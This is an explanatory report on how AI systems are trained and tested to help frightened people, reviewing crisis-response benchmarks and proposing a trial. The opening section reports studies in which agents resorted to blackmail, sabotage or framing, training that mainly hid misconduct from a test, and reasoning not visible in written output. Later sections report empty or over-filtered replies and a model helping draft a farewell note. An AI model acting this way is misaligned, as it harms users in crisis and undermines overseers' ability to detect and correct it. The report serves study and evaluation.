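Research on other kinds of behaviour shows that the training method makes a large difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in invented scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, misconduct fell to about 3%.

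The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. These are quite unlike the tests, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. Yet 3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and also improved the results of a broader audit. The test-like training had not improved other audits, so it mainly kept the test from detecting the problem. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

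Training on documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the texts had discussed.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement by a team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, and it is more recent than the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who worked mainly with older models. It is compatible with their results, because they also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly.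 Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so developers cannot count on a model's written reasoning to reveal which lesson it has learned.

General habits such as honesty and taking fear seriously seem most likely to carry over from training on suicidal crises to helping frightened people. Knowledge of what to do in a suicidal crisis will not carry over, and a habit of slowing people down and inviting them to talk would be harmful in a fire. Training should therefore include pairs of conversations that open with the same frightened words but involve different dangers. For example, "I can't breathe and I'm scared" might come from someone whose doctor has diagnosed panic attacks, or from someone with smoke coming under the door.

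Replies that include the model's reasoning seem to teach it more, but a frightened person needs short replies. Developers could put the longer explanations in training conversations where nobody is in danger. For example, a trainee call-taker might ask why she should repeat an instruction word for word, or a daughter might ask how to help her father through his panic attacks. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way would be brief and accurate in a real emergency, but the advice conversations in *Teaching Claude Why* make it worth trying.

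## Testing how AI systems treat frightened people

In most tests of how AI systems respond to people in crisis, researchers send a model messages from an invented or anonymous person, and a grader scores the replies. This is quick and puts nobody at risk. The results fairly consistently suggest that models are better at avoiding harm and sounding caring than at helping with the next step. But nearly all the messages concern mental health crises, mainly suicide and self-harm, and none of these tests measures what a real frightened person does after reading the reply.

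### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others. The conversations cover 23 kinds of problem, from suicide planning to grief. The 40 conversations about thanatophobia, an intense fear of death, and the 22 about acute emotional distress are the closest to acute fear.

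Each conversation has its own rubric of about ten criteria, which a reply either meets or does not. A clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. If *w* is a criterion's weight, and *m* is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it does not, then:

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here is a short invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
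|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the person may be suicidal | 15 | Yes |
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 20 | No |
| Suggests something that could reduce the distress now | 10 | Yes |
| Shows concern | 5 | Yes |
| Does not lecture | 5 | Yes |
| States that it is not a clinician | 5 | No |

This reply scores 35 out of 60, or 58%. That is lower than the 67% it would score with equal weights, because it missed the most important item. Each model answered every conversation three times. If the second reply also gave the number and the third did not, the scores would be 58%, 92% and 58%, which average 69%. A model's overall score is the average across all 718 conversations.

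Three AI models judged every criterion by majority vote. Rein and colleagues chose these judges from 455 possible trios by comparing their verdicts with those of three clinicians on 75 conversations. The trio agreed with the clinicians (average kappa 0.73) more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). This does not make the judges better clinicians, because a majority vote is steadier than a single rater. A second trio of different judges ranked the tested models almost identically but lowered the median score from 71.4% to 66.6%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

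The best model tested, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The table breaks down the results by what the reply should do. The right-hand column gives the highest score any model achieved in each row.

| What the reply should do | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
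| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models did best where they only had to avoid saying something bad. They did only slightly better when the situation was more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the person was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when the person was already doing so.

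In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about pointing to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 82% of the final replies still offered some route to human help. In 8% of the 200, nothing the model wrote offered a route adequate for the risk, which corresponds to about 3% of all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. The 35.3% figure also overstates the problem because the scoring rule counts only the final reply. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had mentioned help earlier, and the person could presumably still see it on the screen.

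The models seem able to take the steps they missed. Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies beside replies that met a criterion theirs had missed. When given the criterion, the models could usually identify which reply met it, but they still preferred their own. When their replies had failed to point to suitable help, the models defended the omission as correct 39% of the time. The study does not settle whether the clinicians' standard or the models' was better.

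Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its attempts, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1. This is particularly worrying for frightened users because Fable 5's rate rose to 34.2% in conversations where the person was becoming more agitated, but was only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The cause appears to be a filter that reacts more to agitation than to danger, though Rein and colleagues could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. A test that treats every refusal as safe would have counted these empty replies as successes.

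### Weaknesses of the score

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, drafted most of the rubrics. For 659 conversations, it proposed exactly seven criteria, one for each row of the table above. Clinicians reworded 88.5% of these criteria, replaced the weights and added 1,731 more criteria, but the drafts still influenced the test. Nearly every rubric gives credit for stating that the AI is not a clinician, because the model was instructed to include that criterion. Most of the clinicians' own reference answers also began as AI drafts. The reference answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric while editing, so that score does not show how well a person would do without it.

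The user's messages are fixed in advance. The second message is the same whether the first reply calmed the person or alarmed them, so the test cannot detect either effect.

Longer replies also tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.43 within each conversation), because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line adds words. But a calm adult reading 240 words a minute needs about three minutes to read 747 words, so replies that long could be quite wrong for someone in acute fear.

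It is unclear how well the score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply. The replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for those they would not send. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies they would send.

### Other tests of crisis replies

A test that uses an overall rating can give much more favourable results. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sorted 2,046 messages from public datasets into six kinds of crisis and a no-crisis category. An AI judge then rated five models' replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), and the models' averages ranged from 4.5 to 4.9. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.3% for GPT-5 nano to 2.8% for Grok 4 Fast, though Grok's share reached 17.5% on messages about self-harm. Sixty per cent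 of the messages described no crisis, which raises the averages. A reply can also be appropriate overall and still omit several things that a clinician would include, as DistressBench shows.

One of the six categories is "anxiety crisis", which comes closer to panic than anything in the other tests. Most of the models did especially well on it, but when one expert put a message in this category, another called it no crisis about half the time. The category also cannot test whether a model would notice a heart attack, because someone has already sorted its messages as anxiety.

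Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied how a model responds as warning signs accumulate. They had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo 2 32B. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. The therapists checked each reply against guidelines for ethical communication, using the same five behaviours as Santos and colleagues. The model nearly always showed empathy, but it named a specific source of help in only 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in 14%. After a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of such an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh message.

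Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal, which could make a person feel rejected. Every message added a risk factor, so the design cannot separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. Clinicians also disagree about whether withdrawing is wrong. Sentio University's *Original Research* raises the possibility that an AI should stop the exchange and firmly urge the person to contact someone they trust or a crisis service. That seems right in a physical emergency, because an invitation to keep chatting could delay the call. Withdrawing is riskier when someone is alone after a panic attack.

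*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of harms. It started from 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious harm, including suicide, psychosis and homicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages and incomes, and wrote messages in which each user's condition got steadily worse. GPT-5 mini judged that 53% of the replies from four models improved the situation and 37% worsened it. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 87% of the time on average, compared with 26% for Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play.

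As a group, the four models handled early signs of a crisis less well than later ones. Excluding neutral replies, 52% of replies were judged to improve the situation in the first stage of a crisis, compared with 65% in the fourth. These ratings are only the judge's predictions, because the user's decline was scripted in advance and no reply could have stopped it. The judge had also read a description of the harm to expect.

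Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) automated it with simulated patients in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. The 15 patients all have alcohol problems, and each has ten inner states, such as hopelessness, rated from 1 to 5. After every message from the AI therapist, the software interprets the message as the patient would, updates the states and writes the patient's reply. It then generates the events of the patient's following week, including any relapse or suicide attempt.

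Each system treated 30 simulated patients for up to four weekly sessions. The patients came from a set of 15, so some appeared more than once. ChatGPT had 217 adverse outcomes with almost no instructions and 362 with a detailed therapy prompt that included a four-step crisis plan. Gemini had 262 with the same detailed prompt. A carefully written prompt can therefore make a system do worse, at least with these patients. Nine people with relevant clinical knowledge rated the simulation's realism at 3.8 out of 5, a decent score but far from evidence that real patients would fare the same way.

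Steenstra and colleagues also built a deliberately cruel AI therapist as a check. It recorded fewer self-harm crises than the other systems, probably because its patients left before they could mention one. Any test that scores only the people who stay in the conversation will miss crises among those who leave.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the largest of these tests. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply, for example when a model urged the person to seek support and then helped write a farewell note. A checklist that gives points for mentioning a crisis line would miss the harmful content unless it also checked the rest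 of the reply.

These studies agree that models express concern more reliably than they connect people with help, and that they have trouble when the danger is implied. Rein and colleagues cite an independent test in which none of ten general models scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role-plays that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. In these, six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled with subtle or slowly developing risk. The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because most of them rely on simulated users and AI judges and could share the same errors.

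### What the tests leave out

None of these tests includes a fire, a collapsed relative or a fraudster on the phone. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) goes further than most by including domestic violence, rape and child abuse, where the threat comes from another person. But it tests how well systems detect a crisis, and they also need to respond usefully. Physical emergencies have had very little attention. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that evaluations have concentrated too much on emergencies, which may be true of mental health.

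Existing tests also include almost no panic attacks. A proper test would mix messages from people having panic attacks with similar messages from people whose heart is failing, and check whether the model asks the questions that distinguish the two.

The tests are not timed, so a model scores the same whether it gives the essential instruction in its first sentence or its thirtieth. The tests also use written text, so they don't cover the problems of voice calls. The typical 320-word DistressBench reply would take about two minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and a caller cannot skim it. Speech recognition may also fail when someone is screaming or short of breath.

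These tests also don't measure what a real person does next. Steenstra and colleagues use software to generate a simulated patient's actions, and ChatCPR's scores cover the instructions but not the compressions.

The tests also don't systematically check how a reply influences people. None of DistressBench's seven dimensions covers honesty in general. A reply that falsely promised help was coming might earn points for compassion, and would lose points only if the criteria for that conversation penalized the false promise. Several of the tests of legitimate influence would be easy to add, such as whether the words are true and whether the person can still object.

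The model versions that most evaluators test differ from the chatbot apps most people have, so Transluce obtained special access from three developers. Tests of how AI systems treat frightened people should use the actual app or phone line, with its filters, buttons and delays.

### A test with frightened and calm users

Researchers could begin a better test without volunteers by writing pairs of messages that describe the same facts, one in a frightened voice and one in a calm one. "He's collapsed, oh god, he's making this awful gasping noise" and "My husband has collapsed and is gasping occasionally" should both lead to an ambulance and chest compressions. If the instructions differ, the system is responding to the fear instead of the danger. Other pairs would keep the frightened wording and change the facts. Running thousands of these pairs would take a few hours and would rule out the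 worst systems.

In the second stage, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to a frightening or a calm version of the same emergency, and to one of two AI systems. In the frightening version of Case A, for example, a manikin lies on a kitchen floor while an alarm sounds and a clock counts down. The calm version has the same manikin and AI system but no alarm or countdown. Random assignment matters because distressed callers in real emergencies are more likely to be relatives of the patient and to be alone, so researchers can't isolate the effect of distress from those calls.

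| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Correct action completed | Observers who don't know which system helped check for an action chosen in advance, such as compressions in the right place |
| Time to first useful step | Seconds from the person's first message until, for example, their hands are on the chest |
| False statements | Reviewers compare everything the system says or implies with the facts of the scenario |
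| Response to a wrong instruction | A random fifth of volunteers hear one harmless instruction that is visibly wrong |
| Judgement a week later | Volunteers learn how the system influenced them and say whether they would accept it again |

Researchers should include people who give up or hang up in the results. Suppose one system gets 60 of 100 people to act, in a median of 20 seconds. Another gets the same 60 to act just as fast, plus 20 slower people who would otherwise have done nothing. The second system is better, but its median time among those who acted is longer. Researchers should therefore report the share of all participants who acted within 30, 60 and 120 seconds.

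The wrong instruction tests whether people obey the assistant too readily. The person must be able to see the error, as when the assistant sends them toward a door with smoke coming under it, because otherwise it would be reasonable to obey. The calm group shows what people do when they can think the instruction over. If 25% of calm people and 60% of frightened people obeyed, about 35 in every 100 frightened people would have followed an instruction they would probably have rejected when calm. A good assistant would reduce this number without making people slower to follow correct instructions. The wrong instruction should come last so that it does not affect the other measures.

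When volunteers judge their sessions a week later, researchers should ask them about the system's method as well as the result. A happy ending could bias their answers, so researchers could also have them judge a transcript of someone else's session with the ending removed.

Evaluators should not add these measures into a single score, because a system could then make up for lies with extra compliance, as it can in training. It is better to first set limits on false statements and over-compliance, then compare completed actions among the systems that stay within those limits.

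### How many people it takes

Suppose 75% of frightened people complete the right action with an ordinary assistant, and researchers want to know whether a new one raises this to 85%. They want 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. By convention, they also accept a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. These two choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

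people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.75)²

= 7.84 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 247

The trial therefore needs about 250 frightened people per system, or 500 in all. If one in ten drops out or has unusable data, it should recruit about 280 per system. Detecting a smaller improvement takes far more people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. A rise from 75% to 80% would need about 1,090 per system.

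Showing that the new assistant helps frightened people more than calm ones is also harder. If 85% of calm people succeed with either system, it takes about 450 people in each of four groups, or 1,800 in total. A fifth of a 250-person group is only 50 people. That is enough to detect a difference between 25% and 60% of people obeying the wrong instruction, but detecting a difference between 25% and 40% would take about 150 people in each group.

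Such a trial would be expensive compared with running another benchmark, but AI companies can afford the 500 volunteers that the simplest version would need. The evacuation simulation already had nearly that many, with 480 online participants.

### Frightening volunteers, and the alternatives

An ethics committee would rightly object to a test that convinced someone their husband was dying. Milder fear can be acceptable, such as the fear caused by an unannounced smoke alarm in Pennsylvania State University's robot trials. Volunteers can agree to a stressful emergency exercise without knowing when it will start, and they must be able to stop it with one word. Staff should watch them throughout, explain everything immediately afterwards and check on them later. Anyone who heard a wrong instruction needs to learn and practise the right one before going home.

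Giving volunteers the wrong instruction deceives them, which is awkward in a study meant to protect people from being misled. The argument for doing so is that systems will sometimes be wrong in real use, and it is better to learn how people respond from a harmless error in a laboratory. Researchers should at least tell volunteers beforehand that the exercise may include misleading information. This warning would make them somewhat more suspicious than real users, so the trial would probably underestimate how readily real users follow wrong instructions.

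Researchers would also have to exclude people with heart disease and many people with panic disorder, although both groups are among the people most likely to need such an assistant. Testing during treatment could partly solve this problem for panic disorder. Therapists already bring on harmless symptoms, for instance by having a patient breathe fast, so that the patient learns not to fear them. Some patients might agree to use an assistant during such a session, with the therapist beside them.

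Other methods avoid most of the distress, but each leaves something out.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | Smoke, crowds, deadlines and the choice of exit | People know they are safe, and they cannot feel a chest under their hands |
| Building drills | Real stairs, doors and other people | An announced drill frightens few people, and a surprise one can injure them |
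| Recorded emergency calls | Real fear in real voices | The caller cannot react to the new system |

Recorded calls can be useful for testing AI systems if researchers use only one moment from each. They can play a call up to a certain point, ask the system for its next sentence, and compare that sentence with what the rest of the call revealed about the danger. They can't continue the test from there, because the caller's recorded replies respond to the original call-taker, not to the system. The callers never agreed to take part, so researchers also need legal permission and strict control over the recordings.

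Only real emergencies combine strong fear with real consequences, and testing a system in them doesn't require frightening anyone. Once a system has passed the safer tests, an ambulance service could introduce it at its dispatch centres one at a time, in random order, with a human call-taker listening and able to take over. The service could then compare how soon callers begin chest compressions before and after the change.
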